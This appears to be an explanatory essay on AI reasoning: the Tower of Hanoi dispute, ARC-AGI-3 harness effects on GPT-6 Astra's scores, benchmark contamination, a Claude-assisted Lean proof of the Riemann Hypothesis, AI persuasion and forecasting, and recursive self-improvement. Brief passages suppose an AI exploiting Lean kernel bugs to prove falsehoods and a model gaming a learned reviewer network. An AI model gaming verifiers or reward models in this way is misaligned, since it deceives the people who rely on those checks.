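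Lawsen's other main point was that some solutions are too long to write out. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, which fits within a limit of 64,000, but thirteen disks need about 82,000. Some models stopped partway and wrote that the pattern continued. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models succeeded nearly every time in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

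Neither the token allowance nor the program settles the dispute. The collapse began at seven or eight disks, and a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues report, in a reply added to their paper, that models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that makes an illegal move at move 40 has not run out of tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came before the real limit and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write. That might explain why they stop early, but not why they make illegal moves. The program is weak evidence of reasoning because it appears in many programming textbooks.

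Apple's researchers conceded the remaining points. They removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs, but pointed out that the models they tested had already failed River Crossing with three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then repeated both experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the length problem, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks on, and often made legal moves back and forth without making progress.

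The results for River Crossing were very different. When the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini solved cases with as many as 100 pairs. These large cases are easier than their size suggests, because a solver only has to find one pattern and repeat it. With a boat for four, two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, so moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. It had little difficulty with a boat for two. The models Apple tested had failed in that setting with three pairs, so their failure was not common to all reasoning models of the time.

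### How small errors spoil long solutions

The size of a puzzle can also mislead in another way. To move $n$ disks, a solver has to move the $n-1$ smaller ones to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives $2^n - 1$ moves in total. If a solver gets each move right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the attempt, the chance of a perfect solution is

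$$P = p^{\,2^n - 1}.$$

| Disks | Moves | 99.99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 99.7% | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 97% | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 90% | 36% | 0.003% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 4% | about 0% | about 0% |

A solver that gets each move right 99.99% of the time would solve the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi about nine times in ten but the 15-disk version only about once in 26, even though its understanding of the puzzle is the same in both cases. A sharp drop in success on larger puzzles therefore doesn't by itself show that reasoning is absent.

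Apple's figures partly fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. A constant accuracy of 99.3% per move would produce that result, and would lower the success rate to about 3% at nine disks and 0.1% at ten. On a graph, this would look like a sudden loss of ability even though the accuracy per move stayed the same.

But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain these failures. If mistakes were equally likely on every move, the first one would tend to come at about the same point in any long puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks but after fewer than 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from R1's choice of tokens and found that the model collapsed slightly earlier, so randomness was not the main cause either. These models had learned a method but could not apply it reliably at every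 size.

People who know the method also lose their place in a long puzzle, but they would usually notice the mistake and go back. Apple's researchers didn't test any people for comparison. The experiments are good evidence that the models of early 2025 were poor at keeping track of a long procedure and correcting themselves, but much weaker evidence about whether a model can work out what to do.

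Newer models have improved at such puzzles, but unevenly. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of algorithmic problems designed to avoid leaked questions, found that most open models failed every Tower of Hanoi problem with six or more disks. Accuracy on Sudoku fell from 80–90% on a four-by-four grid to below 10% on the standard nine-by-nine grid. GPT-5 still scored 71.68% on the hardest group of problems. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested pencil-and-paper logic puzzles, and the best models solved 27.0% when asked for the answer directly. Models from before late 2024 solved almost none. GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest reasoning setting as with reasoning switched off, even though 35% of the requests at that setting got no answer because of technical failures.

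These results support the sceptics on one point, since plain text prediction, the kind of training they first criticised, did not teach models to solve such puzzles. Training models to reason at length before they answer helped much more, so language models need not be limited to what text prediction alone can teach them.

### How the ARC-AGI tests resist memorisation

A familiar puzzle can show whether a model follows a known method, but not whether the model could have invented one. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to address this limitation, and each task in the first version has its own rule. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the left grid in each pair turns into the right one, and applies the rule to a new grid. In an invented example, each left grid contains a broken line and each right grid contains the same line with the gap filled in. The tasks require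 only ideas that people pick up early in life, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowing more facts doesn't help. A solver also sees too few examples to learn the rule by repetition.

As a further defence, the organisers of the yearly contest report record scores only on tasks that they keep from the public, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Two people who took the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and the organisers kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. Each task is therefore solvable by people without training, though a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them all.

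The best reported score by a language model on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% by July 2026. The low scores had at first looked like strong evidence for the sceptics.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces grids with small games that have no instructions. A player has to try actions, discover what they do, guess the goal and plan a route to it. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games, chosen without regard to their skill at puzzles. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with the median among the people who completed each level, so a program that tries everything does badly. The best model scored 0.50% at launch.

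OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. This is consistent with ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of them, because at least one person solved each game, but individual testers failed some games and took extra actions in others.

### GPT-6 Astra's score and the part memory played

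In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory management. How much these scores prove depends partly on how the harnesses differ.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. Its staff reviewed the model's play and found that the official harness deleted its private reasoning after every action. The model still had a record of its recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again after each action. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and had it summarise the record when the record grew too long. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output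 tokens.

Astra's results show the same effect on a larger scale. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, Astra now carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it keeps all its reasoning, in full or in summary. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with its memory features and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and no such features. TNW also corrects a comparison that it and many others had made between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol had used the standard harness, so its score should be compared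 with Astra's 62.7% in that harness.

Critics argue that the harness accounts for part of the higher score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that researchers attribute Astra's records to heavy prompt optimisation, and that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. This is a fair objection to using the score to rank models, but a weaker one to the claim that Astra can reason, because remembering one's own thoughts reveals nothing about how a game works. The people who played the games could also remember their thoughts, and they would do much worse if they forgot every plan after each move and had to rely on notes.

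Other harnesses give more help than this. In a setup called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for patrolling guards, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what had happened. ARC Prize counts the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad. The software project Strands Agents claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the project's harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Nobody independent has confirmed this, and the project doesn't say whether it used the hidden games.

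Astra's play is better evidence of reasoning than its score alone. In its notes, it recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a shorthand it invented for each game, and wrote plans several steps long. With OpenAI's memory features and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games. On Mitchell's account, intelligence requires a predictive model of one's surroundings. Astra seems to have built one for each game, although each game is a very small world.

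Counting actions favors a model in one respect. A model can write thousands of tokens before each move, while a paid volunteer may find it quicker to press a button and see what happens. The count measures how much experience of the game each player needed, but not how much thinking they did or what they had learned beforehand. For Astra, that earlier learning includes its whole training, and for an adult it includes years of games and everyday life.

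### Leaked questions and practice on similar ones

Researchers call a test contaminated if its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Models train on much of the public web, so this can happen by accident. Shojaee and colleagues noticed a possible case in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school contest that developers often use as a benchmark. People scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 questions were a little easier, but models scored lower. The most likely explanation is that the training data included solutions to the 2024 questions.

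*Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, a report in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, describes a change later in 2026 to a popular ranking of AI models. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the ranking, made a large share of the tasks secret, and the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight. Some of these models may have trained on material close to the old questions. But the new tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, which could have made them harder even for a model that had seen neither set, so contamination may not explain the whole fall.

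ARC-AGI's hidden games reduce the risk that a model has memorised the solutions, but they don't eliminate it. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the games to the developer's computers and trust the company not to keep them. Astra's results offer some reassurance. At low effort, it scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% when it kept its earlier reasoning. If it had simply memorised the solutions, it should have done nearly as well without that reasoning. The gap is what we would expect if Astra worked out each game while playing and needed to remember what it had learned.

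Training on similar tasks is a more serious worry, because it isn't cheating and keeping the test secret doesn't prevent it. ARC Prize publishes 25 demonstration games. A developer could have programmers or another model write thousands more in the same style, then train on them with reinforcement learning. The model would then be familiar with the kind of game in the hidden test, though not with the games themselves. A system that did well on them would show what Chollet calls broad generalisation within one domain, but it wouldn't meet his stricter standard, which requires a problem new to both the system and its developers. ARC Prize can't tell from a score how much of this training a developer did.

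The history of the tests fits this suspicion. Language models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, then improved very fast once each format was public. But models were improving quickly at many other tasks over the same months, so the gains could also reflect a broader improvement in ability. Models also started low on ARC-AGI-3 partly because the test harness discarded their reasoning.

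Cost is the least important of the doubts. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 in total, and its best run with the standard harness cost $26,098. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game, mostly for their time, and estimates that their brains used less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy. These figures matter to a firm choosing between a model and an employee, but they hardly bear on whether the model can reason, and prices for a given level of performance have tended to fall.

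### Results that would change minds

The sceptics' simplest claim, that language models only repeat or lightly edit what they have seen, no longer fits the evidence. Astra solved games whose rules it had to discover, and usually took fewer actions than people did. It is still plausible that models reason well only on the kinds of problem developers have prepared them for. LeCun's claim about the physical world is also still plausible, since success in a small game with fixed rules is little evidence that a model could handle a wet plate. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have closed goals and fully predictable mechanics, unlike most of life.

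The best test of the remaining disagreement would be a new kind of problem that developers learn about only after fixing a model's weights. If Astra or a successor scored near the human level on the first day, with its memory intact and no further training, practice on similar tasks could not explain the score. Marcus and Mitchell would then have to argue that the new problems resembled the old ones in some hidden way. A company could also test this by training two copies of a model, one with puzzle games in its training data and one without. If the copy without them did nearly as well on ARC-AGI-3, its ability must have come from elsewhere. Only developers can run that experiment, and they have little reason to publish a disappointing result.

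LeCun would need something different, such as a language model that learned an unfamiliar physical task with about as much practice as a person needs.

If the best models score near zero again on the next test format under fair conditions, and improve only after developers have had months to train for it, that would be strong evidence against the view that models already reason generally. If a model fails when a game's rules change slightly, in a way that barely troubles people, that would also count against it. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation, which would be harder to practise for because nobody could write down the right answer in advance.

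## Where AI exceeds people and where it falls short

ARC Prize keeps only games that ordinary people can solve, so even a perfect score is weak evidence about whether an AI can solve problems that nobody has solved. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. Two days later, LeCun pointed out that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions.

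### What the Riemann Hypothesis states

Prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves, become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the easiest version of Riemann's proposal, which treats each whole number $x$ above 1 as if it were prime with probability $1/\ln x$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. Adding up these probabilities for the numbers up to $n$ gives an estimate of how many of them are prime.

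For a million, the estimate is about 78,627. The true number is 78,498, so the error is 129. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that the error becomes negligible as a share of the total. The hypothesis is the much stricter claim that the error never grows much faster than $\sqrt{n}$, which is 1,000 when $n$ is a million. Errors of about that size also occur in long runs of coin tosses.

Riemann's own version is about the zeta function, which begins as the sum

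$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Each of them adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave's height grows roughly as $n^\beta$, where $\beta$ is the zero's real part. A single zero with a real part above 1/2 would therefore push the error past the $\sqrt{n}$ limit.

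On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which puts all these zeros within 3/8 of the line, so none has a real part above 7/8. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ primes up to $10^{24}$. If we ignore slowly growing factors, the full hypothesis limits the error in estimating this count to about $10^{12}$, while the weaker result allows about $10^{21}$, a billion times as much. Aaronson still thinks the weaker result already had most of the consequences for number theory.

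Alpöge's proof also covers the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" often includes broader families of L-functions, which the proof doesn't cover.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

On 12 August, Joseph Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Levent Alpöge released his proof exactly 100 days later. His four-page note includes a timeline that runs from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October to 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the note at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

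The argument descends from a method that Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the problem, in which one has to limit the number $N$ of points on a certain kind of curve. The trick is to build a polynomial that equals zero at every one of those points several times over, as $(x-3)^2$ does twice at 3. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats. If each point is a zero $m$ times over, then

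$$N m \le D, \quad\text{so}\quad N \le \frac{D}{m}.$$

The method works if one can make $m$ large without making $D$ too large. It's hard to do anything similar with primes, because one detects repeated zeros by taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no derivatives.

Alpöge says he started from two quite different ideas that had come together in a simplified setting, and steered the work to a realistic setting that resembled it. By his account, Claude then went well beyond him and produced dozens of steps that astonished him. The step he describes is a substitute for repeated zeros that uses theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another. For a sum over primes of length $X$, Claude proposed a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, each imitating multiplicity.

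Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this division of labour. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing power he used, but considers it clear that Claude was not working autonomously. Alpöge is also praising his employer's product, and he published the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, though Maier reports that he rejects the cynical reading of the timing. But other people also think his part was essential. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, in a newspaper report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says that this result, unlike other recent ones, needed the expertise of the person guiding the model.

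The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what a very good mathematician can do with Claude than of what Claude can do alone. Even so, some of the steps were beyond the mathematician. Mint (2026) quotes him as admitting that he released the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

### How mathematicians checked 17 million lines of code

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he didn't want to attach a sloppy write-up to a problem like the Riemann hypothesis and doubted that he could produce a readable one. Many reports also say that a version in words ran to 250,000 pages. Alpöge called that figure a joke and apologised for the confusion, but *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis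 mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) still gave it afterwards, on 4 December.

A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects any step that doesn't follow. It applies the same rules whether a language model or a professor wrote the proof. A proof that passes could still fail to establish the Riemann Hypothesis, because Lean could have a bug or the code could prove something else. For instance, someone could define a different function, call it "zeta" and prove a true but useless theorem about it.

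A joint statement of 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expresses full confidence in the proof on the basis of four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people built the whole library without errors, and all got the same file of raw proof steps.
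3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem matches it exactly.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw steps. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

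The volunteers ran the last check on an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) describes his own check on university computers. He found that the theorems depend on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. An independent kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and proved statements) behind the theorems and found no errors.

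Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's weaknesses to prove something false, because bugs in Lean's kernel have let through proofs that 0 = 1. He saw no sign that this had happened and bet that the proof would stand. A false proof would now have to get past several kernels written by different people. Hindustan Times explains that this is unlikely because a bug in one kernel will probably not occur in another.

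On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof. Their compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. Both prove the same five theorems. Rubinstein reported the next day that six kernels had accepted the compact edition. Most of the original was therefore padding, so its length is a poor measure of how hard the mathematics is.

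### What mathematicians still don't understand

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what it is. Alpöge's note does little to explain the proof. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the note seemed like the work of an insane person and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

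Mathematicians most want to know whether the proof contains new concepts. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said in March that the hypothesis was valuable partly because a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). James Maynard of Oxford thinks it's too early to say how much of Claude's argument is new theory and how much is a clever use of known techniques. His colleague Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof that people had toyed with but never put together. After a first look, he thinks the new proof has completely different ingredients.

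The October proof shows that experts can come to understand an argument that AI produced first. It came with a 199-page paper, which experts had unpacked within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). For the full hypothesis, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further statements in classical language, but it doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that the shorter code is no substitute, because even a short computer proof is not written for a person to study.

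De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, so Alpöge's code isn't one. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians value, but the result is no less of an achievement in the search for true statements. Deciding whether a statement is true and explaining why are different abilities, so it makes sense to score them separately, and Claude did far better at the first.

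A person may also have found a proof. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. Masullo says that it isn't fit for submission. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, considers it credible and without major gaps. Conrad also called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it. If Masullo's proof is correct, people could prove the hypothesis without AI, and the model's advantage was mainly speed.

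Formal acceptance of the proof will take years. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the Riemann hypothesis, and its website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians. No journal had published a full readable account by early December, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the institute can't award the prize before December 2028. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules predate AI and that the institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

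### Progress on a fixed set of problems

A single famous proof could be luck, especially when a company chooses which successes to announce. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a useful supplement because its problems are fixed in advance. It is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and consists of research-level questions whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), it then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved.

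The two scores come from different sets of problems. The first set had 50 and the second has 43, because Epoch corrected the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors could have lowered the early scores, since a model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, but they explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score on, the best model's 5% would have been $5/0.58$, or about 9%, of the sound ones.

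Mathematicians specialise, so probably no single person has the breadth to come close to Astra's score on FrontierMath. But FrontierMath does not test choosing which question to ask, a part of the job that Alpöge did for years.

### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They reasoned that chance plays a large part in both tasks, and that people already do them nearly as well as possible.

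*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Debaters and canvassers are trained to persuade, so a gap that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are already near the limit of persuasiveness.

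The exact wording still protects Narayanan and Kapoor to some extent. Someone who gives ten dollars to a charity is ten dollars poorer, but many people want to give and feel good about it afterwards. Talking a pensioner into sending her savings to a swindler is another matter, because she has strong reasons to resist. The study therefore counts heavily against their reasoning and only moderately against the prediction itself. (No ethics board would approve the direct test.)

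There is less evidence on forecasting. ForecastBench, a running contest organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a version of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier contests, averaged 0.081, while the best language model averaged 0.101. People were ahead, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but only slightly, and the questions covered more than geopolitics. Those models are also more than a year out of date, so these scores don't show who is ahead now.

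The Riemann proof is one example of how people and AI forecast a surprising event. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and Tao had recently suggested 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium problems would be solved by the end of the year. Mowshowitz reports that Claude put the chance of a proof of the hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

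An event with a probability of 0.05% should happen once in 2,000 such cases, and one with a probability of 10% once in ten. Claude's forecast looks much worse, but it covered one problem and a shorter period, so a lower number was justified, though Claude was still overconfident. When Claude later reviewed its mistakes, the biggest was that it hadn't treated the question itself as a clue, since people seldom ask about such a narrow window without a reason. One bad forecast doesn't show that models forecast badly in general, but a shrewd person might have avoided this mistake.

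### Driving, housework and open-ended research

Elon Musk took the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions without human help (level 5 self-driving), although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots can't match what an eight-year-old can do without training (El Cronista, 2026).

LeCun's figure of 20 hours is somewhat misleading because it leaves out the 17 years a learner driver has already spent watching things move and getting out of their way. Level 5 is also a demanding standard. A taxi that drives itself well in one city doesn't meet it, because it can't do the same on a mountain track in the snow. Still, the car lacks the breadth that superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires, and physical work is too big a domain to leave out. Musk named no model and gave no evidence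 in his post, so LeCun has the stronger argument here.

AI also falls short in some work that isn't physical. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

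Two cases are very few, authors may be hard to please when somebody else answers their question, and stronger models have appeared since. But the pattern is still informative, because the agents got through the part of the work that a computer can test, such as whether code runs. It takes judgement to decide whether an experiment answers the question and whether anyone should care.

Long computer tasks are also difficult because an early mistake can go unnoticed while later steps build on it. An AI office assistant arranging a conference might have to take hundreds of small steps in a browser, a calendar and a mailbox. If it books the wrong week in step 12, nothing crashes, and nobody may notice until a speaker is at the airport. Some steps, such as sending an email to 400 people, can't be undone. Williams imagines a world in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle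 to plan a wedding.

### What separates the strengths from the weaknesses

| Task | How one checks success | How easily a model can practise | AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | A program, step by step | Almost without limit | Ahead on some famous problems |
| Persuasion | Money given or opinions changed, within minutes | In very many conversations | Ahead in the AISI and Oxford study |
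| Geopolitical forecasting | The event, often months later | On a limited number of past events | Narrowly behind in October 2025 |
| Open-ended research | The judgement of experts | Slowly | Behind in two cases |
| Housework | A look at the result | Slowly, with real objects or in simulation | Behind |

Task length by itself doesn't explain the table. The work on the Riemann Hypothesis went on for about six weeks and ended in one of the longest arguments ever written. Length does its damage when nobody catches mistakes along the way, as with the Tower of Hanoi. Take an argument of 1.5 million steps, roughly the number of declarations that Rubinstein's kernel checked, and a model that gets each one right 99.99% of the time. Without any checking, the chance of a flawless argument is

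$$0.9999^{1{,}500{,}000} \approx e^{-150},$$

which is practically zero. If a checker rejects each wrong step at once and the model tries again, it needs only about 150 extra attempts. Even a model that is right half the time would finish after about three million attempts, as long as it never gets permanently stuck. (Many of the real declarations come from Mathlib, so Claude didn't have to write them all.) Lean turns a job that requires near-perfect reliability into one that requires patience, and an office assistant has no such help.

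Quick checks also help with reinforcement learning, since a program can score millions of proofs while a panel of scientists reads one paper. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test. Claude's performance fits this. It produced an argument that a computer could check, but neither it nor Alpöge has produced an explanation that people can follow, and no program can test whether an explanation makes sense to a reader.

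AI also needs practice to do a task well, even when the results are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a plate is clean, but robots still wash dishes badly because practice is harder for them to get. A model can attempt a proof a thousand times in parallel overnight, whereas a robot has to pick up each plate in real time and sometimes drops it. Simulators speed up practice, but only to the extent that simulated plates behave like real, wet ones. Persuasion suits machines even though it involves human feelings, because people have written down an enormous number of arguments and success can be measured by counting donations.

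AI has been closing the gaps in testable work far faster than most forecasters expected. Claude failed on the Riemann Hypothesis and succeeded 100 days later. Other abilities won't necessarily improve as quickly. In what Epoch calls a contingent world, each ability needs its own work, so getting faster at proving theorems doesn't automatically make a model a better judge of research. Developers could try to turn judgement into a score by training a second network to imitate expert reviewers, but a model might then learn to get high scores from that network rather than to do good research. This danger is much smaller with Lean, because a wrong proof fails.

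Forecasting should be among the easier gaps to measure, since election forecasts can eventually be checked against the results. Explanation may be the most interesting gap to watch. Rubinstein is already using three companies' models to put the proof into words. Mathematicians will be able to count how many of his thirteen unproved statements the models help to settle, and how many still need a person to make sense of them.

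## Whether AI progress speeds itself up

AI research includes a lot of the kind of testable work that models already do well. If models take over enough of this work, each generation of AI could help produce the next one sooner, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly the research gets harder as it advances.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

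Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) makes the argument in a few sentences. It comes to four premises:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses anybody at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself.
4. Its successors can do the same, again and again, and the improvements don't shrink too quickly.

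Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third premise doesn't quite follow from the first two, because a machine could design better than any person and still be unable to improve on itself. Good never stated the fourth premise, though the argument depends mostly on it. Suppose the first redesign adds 10% to a machine's intelligence, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would be more intelligent than the last, but none would exceed the original by more than about 21%.

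Chalmers tried to fill this gap with the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He pointed to Turing, whose brain can't have differed much from an average one but who was vastly better at designing computers. Drexler's separate research services could drive the same loop, so the argument doesn't require a single machine that rewrites itself.

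### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the fourth premise in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his objections is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ones first. His best example is computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that it takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of chips every two years as it did in the early 1970s.

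Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. Research needs chips, electricity and time for experiments as well as ideas, and faster thinking supplies only the ideas. Finally, he thinks believers have offered very little evidence for such a strong claim. The comparison with Turing concerns differences among people, so it doesn't show that a machine a thousand times as capable as Turing would find the next improvement just as easily. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess.

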